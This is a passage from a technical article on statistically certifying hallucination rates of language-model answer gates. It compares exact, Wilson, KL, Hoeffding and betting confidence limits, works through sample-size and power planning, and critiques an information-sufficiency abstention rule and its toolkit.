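The left-hand side is the chi-square divergence between two yes/no distributions, another measure of how far apart they are. When p is close to p̂, the KL divergence is about half the chi-square divergence, so the two conditions nearly agree. In the running case they give 4.62% and 4.75%.

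The guaranteed KL limit uses the same divergence as the likelihood-ratio limit but allows n·KL to reach 3.00 instead of 1.35, because the Chernoff bound keeps only the exponential part of a tail probability. For a normal distribution at z = 1.645, the exponential part, e^(−z²/2), is 26%, while the tail itself is 5%. The observed rate has to lie further from the true rate to bring the exponential part down to 5%. In large samples, this makes the KL margin about 1.5 times as wide as the likelihood-ratio margin. More data does not reduce that ratio, but a smaller δ does. For a δ of one in a million, the two thresholds for n·KL are 13.8 and 11.3.

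The lower constant has no guarantee behind it. Serov and Zubkov (2012), in *A full proof of universal inequalities for the distribution function*, prove that for a count k of at least one but below np − 1,

Φ(−√(2n·KL(k/n‖p))) < F(k; p) < Φ(−√(2n·KL((k+1)/n‖p))),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The left-hand expression is the probability that the likelihood-ratio method assigns to k or fewer errors, so the method always understates it. Consequently the exact limit for 12 errors lies between the likelihood-ratio limits for 12 and 13 errors, which are 4.62% and 4.92%. The inequality also means that the likelihood-ratio limit is always too low to guarantee coverage, although with 12 errors the shortfall is only a fifth of a percentage point.

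### Five limits for 12 errors in 400 answers

The table applies each method to the running case at 95% confidence. The second-to-last column gives the largest number of errors in 400 answers that each method would accept for a 5% target. The last column gives the probability that a gate with a true error rate of exactly 5% makes no more than that many errors.

| Method | Upper limit | Meets 5% target | Most errors accepted | Chance that a 5% gate passes |
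|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 4.62% | Yes | 13 | 6.1% |
| Wilson | 4.75% | Yes | 12 | 3.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 4.82% | Yes | 12 | 3.6% |
| KL | 5.57% | No | 10 | 0.9% |
| Hoeffding | 9.12% | No | None possible | 0% |

With the same 12 errors, the gate passes under three methods and fails under the other two, KL and Hoeffding. Those failures are not evidence that the gate's hallucination rate is above 5%, because they result from loose bounds on a probability that the operator could have computed exactly. An operator who uses the KL limit and asks for a 5% chance of false certification gets a test with less than a 1% chance, so good gates fail more often.

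By contrast, the likelihood-ratio method accepts 13 errors, as the Wald rule does, so its chance of false certification can reach about 6.1%, above the stated 5%.

A published certificate should name the method, because an operator who computes several limits and reports the lowest might report one that has no guarantee. Picking the lowest of only the exact, KL and Hoeffding limits does no harm, because with yes/no labels the lowest is always the exact limit.

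### A perfect record

When a gate makes no errors, F(0; p) is simply (1−p)^n, and the Clopper–Pearson limit has a closed form:

p_U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

When there are no errors, the KL limit equals the exact binomial limit. With p̂ = 0, the divergence is −ln(1−p), and the condition −n·ln(1−p) ≤ ln(1/δ) is the same as (1−p)^n ≥ δ. The Chernoff bound is exact here because λ can grow without limit. As it does, e^(−λX) approaches 1 if there are no errors and 0 if there are any, so its mean approaches the exact probability of no errors. For 400 answers with no errors, the limit is 0.75%. Langford's simpler formula, ln(1/δ)/n, is always slightly higher and also rounds to 0.75%.

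The likelihood-ratio limit is at its worst when no hallucinations are observed. After 400 clean answers it would be 0.34%, but a gate with that true rate produces 400 clean answers 26% of the time. The limit would certify a 5% target after 27 clean answers, but a gate with a true rate of 5% produces 27 clean answers one time in four.

### Why use the KL limit at all?

For yes/no labels and one fixed gate, the exact limit is lower than the KL limit whenever there is at least one error, and it is just as easy to compute. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) therefore recommends the exact binomial limit for every loss that takes only the values 0 and 1. The KL limit is still useful for planning, proofs and graded scores.

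For planning, it gives a simple formula. If the operator expects an observed rate x below the target h*, the KL limit will meet the target once

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / KL(x‖h*).

The exact limit requires a search over sample sizes and error counts. The formula shows directly how the required number depends on δ and on the distance between x and h*.

Exponentials are easier to handle in proofs than binomial sums or beta quantiles. A lemma in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) shows that the lower Clopper–Pearson limit for an unknown probability p is at least p/2 when the sample size n is large enough. The proof supposes that the true probability is only p/2 and uses a Chernoff bound to show that a count of at least 3np/4 would then have probability at most e^(−np/20). This exponential bound is used to find how large the sample must be, and the certificate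 itself can still use the exact limit.

Exponential bounds are also convenient when a claim must hold for many candidate models at once, since dividing δ among N candidates adds only ln N to the constant. Bertran and colleagues needed such a claim for AI research agents that repeatedly tested their models on the same validation set. With up to 50 queries and seven improvements, each agent could have received about 14 million different sequences of feedback before its last improvement. For an image classifier with about 94% accuracy on 5,000 validation images, Hoeffding's method gave an interval extending 4.70 percentage points on either side. The KL method reduced this to 2.50 points below and 1.99 above. An exact binomial interval with the same division of δ would have been narrower, though the difference matters less when δ is this small.

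### Scores between 0 and 1

Some evaluations grade answers instead of marking them right or wrong. An operator might score each answer by the share of its claims that are false. The total is then no longer a binomial count, and the Clopper–Pearson argument does not apply. The KL limit remains valid. For any score s between 0 and 1, the curve e^(−λs) lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, so

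e^(−λs) ≤ 1 − s + s·e^(−λ).

After averaging both sides, the left side is at most 1 − p + p·e^(−λ), where p is now the true average score. The Chernoff bound for yes/no labels has the same factor, so the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

The Hoeffding–Bentkus limit is often lower than the KL limit. Under Bentkus's inequality, the probability of a total graded score of k or less is at most e ≈ 2.72 times the corresponding binomial probability, with k rounded up to a whole number. The method takes the smaller of this bound and the Chernoff bound and inverts the result as before. For graded scores that add up to 12 over 400 answers, it gives 5.3%, compared with 5.6% for the KL limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues omit the factor e from the formula. Their losses are 0 or 1, so the binomial probability is exact and their version reduces to the Clopper–Pearson limit, but the factor is needed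 for graded scores.

Neither limit takes account of how much the scores vary. Suppose that in each of 400 answers exactly 3% of the claims are false. The scores do not vary at all, yet the KL limit is still 5.57%, as if 12 answers had been entirely false and 388 entirely correct. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops limits that adapt to the variance. For each candidate rate R, one imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the scores will turn out below R. After i answers with scores L_1, …, L_i, the gambler has

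K_i(R) = ∏_{j=1}^{i} [1 − ν_j · (L_j − R)].

The stake ν_j depends only on earlier scores and is larger when those scores have varied little. If R is the true average, every bet is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. The upper limit is the smallest R for which the money exceeds 1/δ. The one-sided stakes in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* give a limit of about 3.8% for the 400 identical scores.

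That paper compared the methods on simulated data, repeating each setting a million times. The betting limit was the tightest of the guaranteed limits for all the graded distributions tested and about as good as Hoeffding–Bentkus for yes/no outcomes. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) also finds it typically tighter than other limits with a finite-sample proof, and notes that the guarantee covers only one threshold at a time. Betting limits don't offer this gain for yes/no labels, where the average score already determines the variance and the exact binomial limit is available.

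## How many labelled answers a target needs

Before collecting any labels, an operator can work out which results would earn a certificate and how likely those results are. The simplest case is a perfect record. A gate with a true hallucination rate of h* gives n right answers in a row with probability (1 − h*)^n, and this must be at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − h*).

For a 5% target at 95% confidence, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the operator needs 59 clean answers. Reliability engineers use the same formula for components that either work or fail, and call the test a success run. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) reviews its theory, and Jose (2023) calls it one of the most common justifications for a sample size in quality control.

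The "rule of three" is a shortcut for 95% confidence. Since ln 20 is just under 3 and −ln(1 − h*) is slightly larger than h*, 3/h* clean answers are always enough to certify h*. Conversely, n clean answers give an upper limit of about 3/n on the hallucination rate.

| Target | Clean answers needed, 95% confidence | Rule of three | Clean answers needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 90 |
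| 2% | 149 | 150 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more labelled answers, but a target ten times stricter requires about ten times as many. The second increase is easy to underestimate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses the zero-error test to decide how many transcripts of AI agents to review. For a 5% violation rate, it correctly gives 59 transcripts, or 119 if the reviewer misses half of the violations. For a 2.5% rate, it gives 99 and 199, but the formula gives 119 and 239.

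Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the formula to safety benchmarks, where an error is a harmful reply. A run with no harmful replies on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, gives an upper limit of 0.57%, which certifies a 1% target. The run is far too short to certify 0.1%, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful replies 59% of the time. Certifying 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

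### A good gate can fail

These numbers control the risk of certifying a bad gate, but they do not make a good gate likely to pass. The probability that a good gate passes is called the power of the test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats certifying language models as a hypothesis test with both kinds of error, and points out that a test on a small set of human labels can be valid and still have little power. It therefore adds verdicts from a second language model acting as a judge.

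The 59-answer test has very little power. A gate with a true rate of 2.5%, half the target, passes only 22% of the time. A gate with a true rate of 1% passes 55% of the time, and the true rate must be below 0.4% for an 80% chance of passing. Stricter targets have the same problem, because a gate with half the target rate passes the zero-error test with a probability of about √δ, whatever the target. For example, the 299-answer test for a 1% target rejects a gate with a true rate of 0.5% about 78% of the time.

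The remedy is to label more answers and allow some errors. For each number of errors, the table gives the smallest number of answers at which the exact limit certifies a 5% target. In every row, a gate that misses the target has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Errors allowed | Answers needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
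| 0 | 59 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 40% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 47% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 53% |
| 12 | 386 | over 99% | 83% |

Allowing the first error adds 34 answers to the number required, and allowing the twelfth adds 25. The observed error rate that passes rises from 1.1% with one error in 93 answers to 3.1% with 12 in 386.

The operator has to choose a row before seeing any labels. Suppose the operator instead labels 59 answers and, if one of them is wrong, labels another 34 and applies the second row. A gate with a true rate of 5% passes the first test 4.8% of the time, and another 2.6% of the time it makes one error in the first 59 answers and none in the next 34. It therefore passes 7.5% of the time in total, so the certificate no longer has 95% confidence.

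In the running case, the test allows up to 12 errors in 400 answers. A gate with a true error rate of 2% passes 94% of the time, but the chance falls to 79% at 2.5%, 58% at 3% and 19% at 4%. If the gate's true rate is the observed 3%, the operator had a 42% chance of failing the test and would have needed more than 400 answers to pass reliably.

### Planning for 80% or 90% power

To plan the sample size, the operator needs a guess at the gate's true error rate, r, perhaps from a pilot or an earlier version of the system. For each sample size n, the operator finds c, the largest number of errors the exact limit would accept. The chance that the gate passes is F(c; r), the binomial probability of c or fewer errors. The operator increases n until this chance reaches 80% or 90%. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, call this chance the availability of the certificate.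 They compared the formula with simulations in 432 settings, and the average difference was less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The KL planning formula, n ≥ ln(1/δ) / KL(r‖h*), gives a rougher estimate from the guessed rate r. For a true rate of 2.5% and a target of 5%, the divergence is about 0.0080, so the estimate is 3.00 / 0.0080, or about 375 answers. The table compares this estimate with the exact calculation for other true rates, at the same 5% target and 95% confidence.

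| True rate | Answers for 80% power | Answers for 90% power | KL estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93 | 93 | 87 |
| 1% | 124 | 153 | 122 |
| 2% | 234 | 311 | 247 |
| 2.5% | 361 | 506 | 375 |
| 3% | 601 | 832 | 614 |
| 4% | about 2,700 | about 3,700 | 2,659 |

The KL estimate is close to the 80% column, although its formula has no power term. With 375 answers, the KL limit itself allows at most 9 errors, so a gate with a true rate of 2.5% would pass about 54% of the time. The exact limit allows 11, which raises the chance to 77%. The agreement with 80% is partly a coincidence of δ = 0.05. Under a normal approximation, the numerator for 80% power would be (1.645 + 0.842)²/2 = 3.09, close to the KL formula's ln 20 = 3.00. For 90% power it would be 4.28, which somewhat overestimates the exact requirement.

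*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a normal approximation with an explicit power term, to plan a test of whether AI judges change their verdicts more often than random variation would explain. In the notation used here, and with a one-sided test, the formula is

n ≥ [z_{1−δ} · √(h*(1−h*)) + z_{power} · √(r(1−r))]² / (h* − r)²,

where z_{power} is 0.842 for 80% and 1.282 for 90%. For a true rate of 3% and 80% power it gives about 630 answers, compared with the exact 601. The paper's own example is two-sided, and its figure of 185 items would fall to about 150 with a one-sided test.

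Labelling more answers can lower a gate's chance of passing. At a true rate of 2.5%, the chance is 80% with 361 answers but 74% with 385, because the gate allows 11 errors at both sizes. With 386 answers it allows 12 errors, and the chance rises to 83%. Operators should therefore choose a sample size at which the number of allowed errors has just increased.

### When the true rate is close to the target

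The last rows of the table are expensive because the divergence shrinks with the square of the distance between the two rates. Near the target,

KL(r‖h*) ≈ (h* − r)² / (2h*(1 − h*)),

so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of answers. A gate at 4% needs more than four times as many as a gate at 3%. At 4.5%, the KL estimate is about 11,000. If labels are expensive, improving the gate may cost less than proving that a mediocre one meets its target.

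Priye and colleagues found that the distance between the true error rate and the target affects the number of answers needed per certificate much more than the number of certificates does. With a 10% target, a 5% true error rate and 80% availability, one certificate needs 179 answers. If the operator wants separate certificates for 50 groups, such as 50 software tools, and an overall false-certification risk of 5%, each group gets a δ of 0.001 and needs 450 answers. With 500 groups, each needs 600. But if the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, the requirement for each of 50 groups rises from 450 to 13,407. The total still grows with the number of groups, and 50 groups need 22,500 answers even when the true error rate is 5%.

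A model with a very low error rate still needs many labelled answers if the target is similarly low. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) cites a violation rate of 0.0559% for GPT-5.2-Thinking on OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks. If that is the true rate and the target is 0.1%, the model would pass the 2,995-prompt zero-error test only 19% of the time, and the KL estimate of the number of prompts needed is about 26,000. The paper's alternative to uniform sampling is to learn which inputs tend to cause failures and concentrate the tests on them.

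### Only answered questions count

These sample sizes count only answers that pass the gate. At the running case's answer rate of 40%, an operator who needs 601 answers must ask the system about 1,500 questions. Certifying a 0.1% target would take about 7,500 questions even with no hallucinations. If the gate is already fixed, the operator can save some work by labelling only the answers that pass it.

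A stricter gate usually makes fewer errors, but it also leaves fewer answers to support the certificate. Suppose that with the same 1,000 questions the operator could fix one of four thresholds in advance:

| Answers given | True rate | Errors allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3% | 12 | 58% |
| 200 | 2% | 4 | 63% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 74% |
| 50 | 0.5% | None possible | 0% |

The strictest of the four gates has the lowest true hallucination rate, but the operator cannot certify it because 50 answers are too few, even if all are correct. A gate must answer at least 59 of the 1,000 questions to be certified at 5%. The true rates in this example are invented. If a stricter threshold reduced them less, the chance of passing could fall from the first tightening.

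*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) shows that the same number of labels can give different results across languages. With 500 labels and a 5% error target, the decision system Perplexity Decider was certified for English in every random split of the data, but for Khmer (km) in only 12% of splits. Another system, gpt-6-luna, could handle 24% of English requests under its certified gate, but an average of only 6% in the other languages. A split with no certificate counts as handling no requests, so these shares of requests reflect both failed certificates and strict thresholds.

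When the operator fixes the number of questions, the number of answers is random, and using its expected value in the availability formula can overestimate availability. In one small example from Priye and colleagues, this shortcut predicted that the system would serve 50% of requests under a certificate, while the exact expected share was 28%. If the gate is fixed in advance, the operator can avoid the problem by asking questions until the planned number of answers is reached. This stopping rule depends only on whether the gate answers, so it does not favour samples with few errors.

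The calculations also assume that the questions are independent. Related questions add less information. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimates that 40 programming tasks from two code repositories provide about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

### Studies of small evaluation sets

Many evaluation sets for language models are too small for any of these tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several, including a mathematics competition with 15 problems and LiveBench, which averages 55 examples per task. It also analyses a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. Even a perfect score gives an upper limit on the error rate of 18% with 15 questions, 14% with 20 and 5.3% with 55, so none of these sample sizes is large enough to certify a 5% target.

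Bowyer and colleagues are mainly concerned with the error bars that researchers put on evaluation scores. Researchers often justify the Wald interval by the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets of each size for every accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed answers, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval stayed close to their nominal levels at all four sizes, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one. They consider the exact interval too wide.

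For certificates, this advice has the same weakness as Agresti and Coull's averages, since only about 5% of the simulated accuracies correspond to error rates below 5%. But the Bayesian interval comes very close to the exact guarantee. It assumes that all accuracies are equally likely before any answers are seen, which makes its one-sided upper limit equal to the exact limit calculated with one extra right answer. It would certify a 5% target after 58 answers without an error instead of 59, with a false-certification risk of 5.1%.

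Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, extended this work with simulations of 15 to 100 items, using artificial data and samples from real benchmarks. For a single yes/no rate, the recommendation is again the Wilson interval. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. For example, if a gate has made no errors in the sample, every resample is also error-free, so the bootstrap's upper limit is 0% however small the sample.

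The two studies disagree about how to compare two models on the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method. In Arawjo's simulations, Bonett and Price's adjusted Wald interval had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster, while the Bayesian method deteriorated above about 125 items. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, implements the recommended methods and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. For a single rate, it defaults to a two-sided 95% Wilson interval. If no answer contains a hallucination, it takes 73 answers to bring the interval's upper end below 5%.

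Comparing two systems also takes far more data than certifying one. Kaur calculates that showing a reduction in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, using a one-sided test with 80% power, takes about 3,679 prompts per model, whereas 299 prompts with no harmful responses certify a 1% target. These figures overstate the difference because the 299-prompt test has no power requirement. An 80% chance of certifying the 0.5% model against a 1% target takes about 1,900 prompts by the exact limit, roughly a quarter of the total for both models in the comparison.

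## The KL information requirement for a single answer

The KL limit applies the Bernoulli KL divergence to a count of wrong answers in a labelled sample. Two other methods use the same formula without a labelled sample. One bounds the sampling error when a model answers a single question many times, and the other estimates how much information a model needs before it should answer a single question. All three can start from the same figure of 5% or 95%, so they are easy to confuse, but they compare different probabilities.

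### Many answers to one question

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) uses the divergence to decide when a system should return a program. A language model writes n programs for one task and then a set of test inputs, without expected outputs. A sandbox runs every program on every input, and programs with identical outputs form a group. If the largest group contains at least a share τ of the programs, the system returns a program from that group. Otherwise it abstains.

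Let C be the probability that a new program behaves like a particular candidate. If C is below τ, the candidate's group can still reach τ by luck, and the Chernoff bound limits the chance of this:

P(observed share ≥ τ) ≤ exp(−n · KL(τ‖C)).

When C is 0.2 below τ, Ravuri and Amarasinghe put the divergence at about 0.14, which gives a bound of about one in a million for 100 programs. That divergence is right for a τ of 95%, but for a τ of 60% it is 0.08, and the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

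Here n is the number of unchecked programs generated for the same task, so the bound concerns the model's consistency. If a model misreads a task in the same way 98% of the time, the largest group will usually pass a 95% threshold with a wrong program, and generating more programs makes this more likely. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the method cut the error rate among returned programs from about 65% to 2%. A stricter threshold cut it to 0%, with programs returned for 15.6% of the tasks. Ravuri and Amarasinghe examined the remaining errors and attribute them to misread prompts, which repeated generation cannot detect.

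### The prior, the budget and the requirement

In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and Chlon (2025) use the KL divergence to measure how much information it takes to raise a probability of success. They study questions that come with several passages of evidence. Language models often give different probabilities when the passages are reordered, although the order should not matter. The researchers therefore shuffle the passages several times and record, for each ordering k, the probability q_k that the answer passes a yes/no test, such as matching the key. For true/false questions, q_k comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two labels, rescaled to add up to one.

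The rule uses these quantities:

- The prior, q̄, is the average of the q_k. The worst-case prior, q_lo, is the lowest of them.
- The information budget, Δ̄, is the average of KL(p_ref‖q_k) over the orderings, with each term capped at 6 nats. Here p_ref is the probability of success according to a trusted reference.
- The information requirement is KL(1−h*‖q_lo). Chlon and colleagues call it bits-to-trust (B2T), although they measure it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.
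- The information sufficiency ratio (ISR) is the budget divided by the requirement.

The system answers if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise it abstains or looks for more evidence.

"Prior" is a slightly misleading name, because the model is given the evidence, but not the reference, when it produces the q_k. In the experiments, the reference is the known correct answer, so p_ref is 1 and each term of the budget is −ln q_k. In practice, the reference must come from an independent check, such as a database lookup before the system answers or unit tests on a drafted program. Chlon and colleagues say their method does not cover questions with no such check.

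When the reference is a known answer, the budget measures how far the model still is from the right answer, so better evidence lowers it. Chlon and colleagues tested this with four-passage prompts, each randomly assigned zero to three supportive passages. Each additional supportive passage lowered the budget by about 0.375 nats, and going from none to three lowered the hallucination rate by 17.6 percentage points. The 2025 preprint reports the same change in the budget as an increase, but the revised version reports a decrease, which follows from the definition.

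Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 50% under five orderings and 2% under a sixth. The budget is the average of five terms of 0.69 and one of 3.91, which is 1.23 nats. For a 5% target, the requirement at the worst-case prior of 2% is 3.52 nats. The ratio of budget to requirement is 0.35, so the system abstains.

If all six orderings gave 50%, the budget would be 0.69 nats, the requirement 0.49 and the ratio 1.40, so the system would answer. It would also answer at any other common value of q below 95%, unless the cap applies. Because 1 is further from q than 0.95 is, the budget, KL(1‖q), exceeds the requirement, KL(0.95‖q). With a known answer as the reference, the rule therefore abstains in this range only if the orderings disagree enough or the cap has reduced the budget. The cap matters when q_lo is below about 0.15%, because the requirement then exceeds 6 nats and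 no budget can meet it.

The formula also gives the wrong requirement when q_lo is above 95%. The model already meets the target, so it should need no further information, but at a q_lo of 99%, for example, the formula requires KL(0.95‖0.99) = 0.04 nats. If every ordering gave the right answer a probability of 99%, the budget would be only 0.01 nats, and the algorithm published by Chlon and colleagues would abstain. An implementation has to set the requirement to zero whenever q_lo is above 95%.

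### Why a smaller budget cannot reach the target

The requirement comes from an inequality about probability distributions. Let P(y) be the reference probability of each possible answer y, let S_k(y) be the model's probability under ordering k, and let S̄(y) be the average of the S_k(y). Suppose the right answers have a total probability of p under the reference and q̄ under the model's average. For the budget without a cap, the claim is

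Δ̄ ≥ KL(p‖q̄).

The budget is the average over k of

KL(P‖S_k) = Σ_y P(y) · ln[P(y)/S_k(y)].

The logarithm is concave, so the average of ln S_k(y) is at most ln S̄(y). Replacing the first with the second can only make the sum smaller, which gives

Δ̄ ≥ KL(P‖S̄).

KL divergence is convex, so its average over orderings is at least the divergence at the average probability. For example, suppose two orderings give the right answer probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the reference is certain of that answer. The two divergences are 0.11 and 2.30 nats, so the budget, which is their average, is 1.20 nats. At the average probability of 50%, the divergence is only 0.69 nats.

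The other step sorts all the possible answers into right and wrong ones. The divergence splits exactly into three parts:

KL(P‖S̄) = KL(p‖q̄) + p · D_right + (1−p) · D_wrong.

D_right is the divergence between the reference and the model's average after both are restricted to the right answers and rescaled to sum to one. D_wrong is the same for the wrong answers. Neither can be negative, so dropping them leaves KL(P‖S̄) ≥ KL(p‖q̄), which completes the proof. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which merging outcomes into fewer categories never increases a divergence.

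The two sides are equal if all the orderings give the same probabilities and the reference changes only the totals for right and wrong answers, leaving the proportions within each group unchanged. True/false questions have only one answer in each group, so any gap comes from the orderings. Chlon and colleagues measured the gap on 3,059 such questions, using the label the model preferred. The gap averaged 0.104 nats for Qwen2-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models.

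If the budget is below KL(0.95‖q̄), the reference cannot give the right answers a total probability of 95%. The rule replaces q̄ with q_lo, which makes the requirement stricter because the divergence grows as q falls further below 95%. Adding orderings can only lower q_lo and so raise the requirement. The requirement rules out budgets that are too small, but meeting it does not by itself certify an error rate.

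### The requirement in numbers

The table gives the requirement in nats for several worst-case priors and two targets.

| Worst-case prior | Target 5% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 1.99 | 2.22 |
| 2% | 3.52 | 3.82 |
| 0.1% | 6.36 | 6.78 |

With an information budget of 2.0 nats and a target hallucination rate of 5%, the system answers if the worst-case prior is 10%, because the ratio of the budget to the required information is just above 1. If the worst-case prior is 2%, the ratio is 0.57 and the system abstains.

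The requirement grows with the logarithm of 1/q. Written out,

KL(0.95‖q) = 0.95 · ln(1/q) + 0.05 · ln(1/(1−q)) − 0.199.

For small q the middle term almost vanishes. Each tenfold reduction in q then adds about 0.95 · ln 10, or 2.2 nats, to the requirement, which grows without limit as q approaches zero. Chlon and colleagues use this to explain hallucinations about rare facts. If the model initially gives the right answer a very low probability, it takes a lot of information to make that answer reliable.

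The target has little effect by comparison. At a prior of 10%, tightening the target from 5% to 1% raises the requirement by 0.23 nats, and even a target of zero requires only ln 10, or 2.30 nats. With labelled answers, the same tightening raises the number of clean answers needed from 59 to 299. The information requirement does not depend on sample size or δ, so raising the confidence from 95% to 99% would not change it.

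Conversely, a given budget and prior determine p_max, the highest success probability at which KL(p_max‖q̄) does not exceed the budget. At a prior of 10%, a budget of 0.5 nats allows a success probability of at most 49.5%, 1 nat allows 68.9%, and 2 nats allow 95.1%. From 2.30 nats upwards, the inequality allows any success probability, including 100%. Chlon and colleagues call 1 − p_max the risk of hallucination.

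### The toolkit's weakened prompts

Hassana Labs, the organisation behind the paper, also published an open-source toolkit called hallbayes. The repository's front page now describes a different tool, but a software directory entry, SourcePulse's *hallbayes by leochlon*, summarises the original documentation. The toolkit compares the full prompt with weakened versions of it. It can erase or reorder any evidence in the prompt. If there is no evidence, it masks names, numbers and titles in the question. The prior is the probability of some event under the weakened prompts, which is closer to the usual meaning of "prior".

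The budget measures how much more likely the model's decision is with the full prompt than with weakened prompts. The 2025 preprint's formula, the average of ln[P(y)/S_k(y)], suits this if P comes from the full prompt and S_k from weakened prompt k. The toolkit therefore needs no database or verifier, unlike the method in the revised paper.

The toolkit also appears to measure a different event by default. Its printed results record whether the model chose to "answer" or "refuse", and SourcePulse lists "Correct/Incorrect" as an optional alternative. With the default event, a high q means that the model is likely to choose "answer" on the weakened prompt, whether or not its answer would be right. The documentation warns of a related problem with arithmetic questions. The model may recognise the pattern of a sum even after masking, so the full prompt adds little information and the toolkit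 may abstain.

The company deepset built the calculator into an experimental package for Haystack, its framework for language-model applications, and has since archived the package. deepset's *Calculating a Hallucination Score with the OpenAIChatGenerator* shows results for GPT-4o on questions about the Nobel Prize in Physics:

| Question | Budget | Requirement | Ratio | Risk bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
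| 2019 winner, no evidence | 8.2088 | 1.8947 | 4.332 | 0.000 | Answer |
| 2019 winner, with evidence | 12.0000 | 1.8947 | 6.333 | 0.541 | Answer |
| 2022 winner, evidence on other topics | 0.0000 | 1.8947 | 0.000 | 1.000 | Refuse |

A fourth run, which retrieved the 2019 evidence from a small document store, gave the same figures as the second row. The program also lists a margin of 0.2 nats, which is too small to change any of these decisions.

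### What seven samples do to the prior

The requirement is the same to four decimal places in all four runs, although the prompts differ. It equals KL(0.95‖1/9). The most likely explanation is that the toolkit asked the model seven times, found no "answer" decisions for at least one weakened prompt, and applied add-one smoothing. Add-one smoothing (Laplace's rule of succession) estimates a probability as (s+1)/(N+2) after s successes in N trials, so zero successes in seven trials gives 1/9, or about 11%. The explanation is an inference from the printed number, and a fixed lower limit of 1/9 on the prior would produce the same result.

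Some correction is unavoidable. An estimate of exactly zero would make the requirement infinite, and the system would never answer. But add-one smoothing makes the requirement depend mostly on how many times the toolkit asked:

| Samples, no successes | Smoothed prior | Requirement at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 1.34 nats |
| 7 | 11.1% | 1.89 nats |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.74 nats |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.20 nats |
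| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.37 nats |

If the true prior is 0.1%, the correct requirement is about 6.4 nats. Seven samples will contain no successes 99.3% of the time, and the calculator will then use 1.89 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, the ratio of budget to requirement would be 2.1 by this estimate but 0.63 with the true prior, so the system would answer when it should abstain under its own rule.

The estimated requirement can also be too high. After zero successes in seven trials, the exact 95% upper limit on the prior is 35%, and a prior of 35% would require only 0.8 nats. A cautious operator would need a lower limit on the prior, but with no successes that limit is zero for any number of samples.

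Add-one smoothing assumes that all values of the unknown probability are equally likely before any data are observed. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that this treats a probability between 0 and 0.0001 as no more plausible than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many events happen only rarely, so very small probabilities deserve more weight. They surely also deserve more weight when a model has lost the evidence it needs and has been told to refuse in that case.

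With a budget of 12 nats, the risk bound of 0.541 is possible only if the average prior is about 10⁻¹². The worst-case prior cannot be above the average, yet in the same run it is 1/9, about a hundred billion times higher. The program seems to have replaced the same zero count with a tiny constant in one place and with 1/9 in another. This also explains why the run with evidence has a worse risk bound than the run without it.

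The ratio of 6.3 depends on this mismatch. If the prior were 10⁻¹² throughout, the same model responses would require 26 nats, and the budget of 12, which looks like a cap, would give a ratio of 0.46, so the system would refuse. If the prior were 1/9 throughout, the budget could be at most ln 9, or 2.20 nats, and the ratio at most 1.16, so the system could answer only by a narrow margin.

Reading the model's probabilities directly avoids most of this. Chlon and colleagues' experiments use label probabilities, so one run per ordering can reveal a q of 0.001 without a thousand samples. leochlon's *Berry*, the tool now on the repository's front page, also requires these probabilities. It works with OpenAI-compatible services and Gemini models that return them, but does not yet support Anthropic, whose OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for them.

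## Whether meeting the information requirement certifies an error rate

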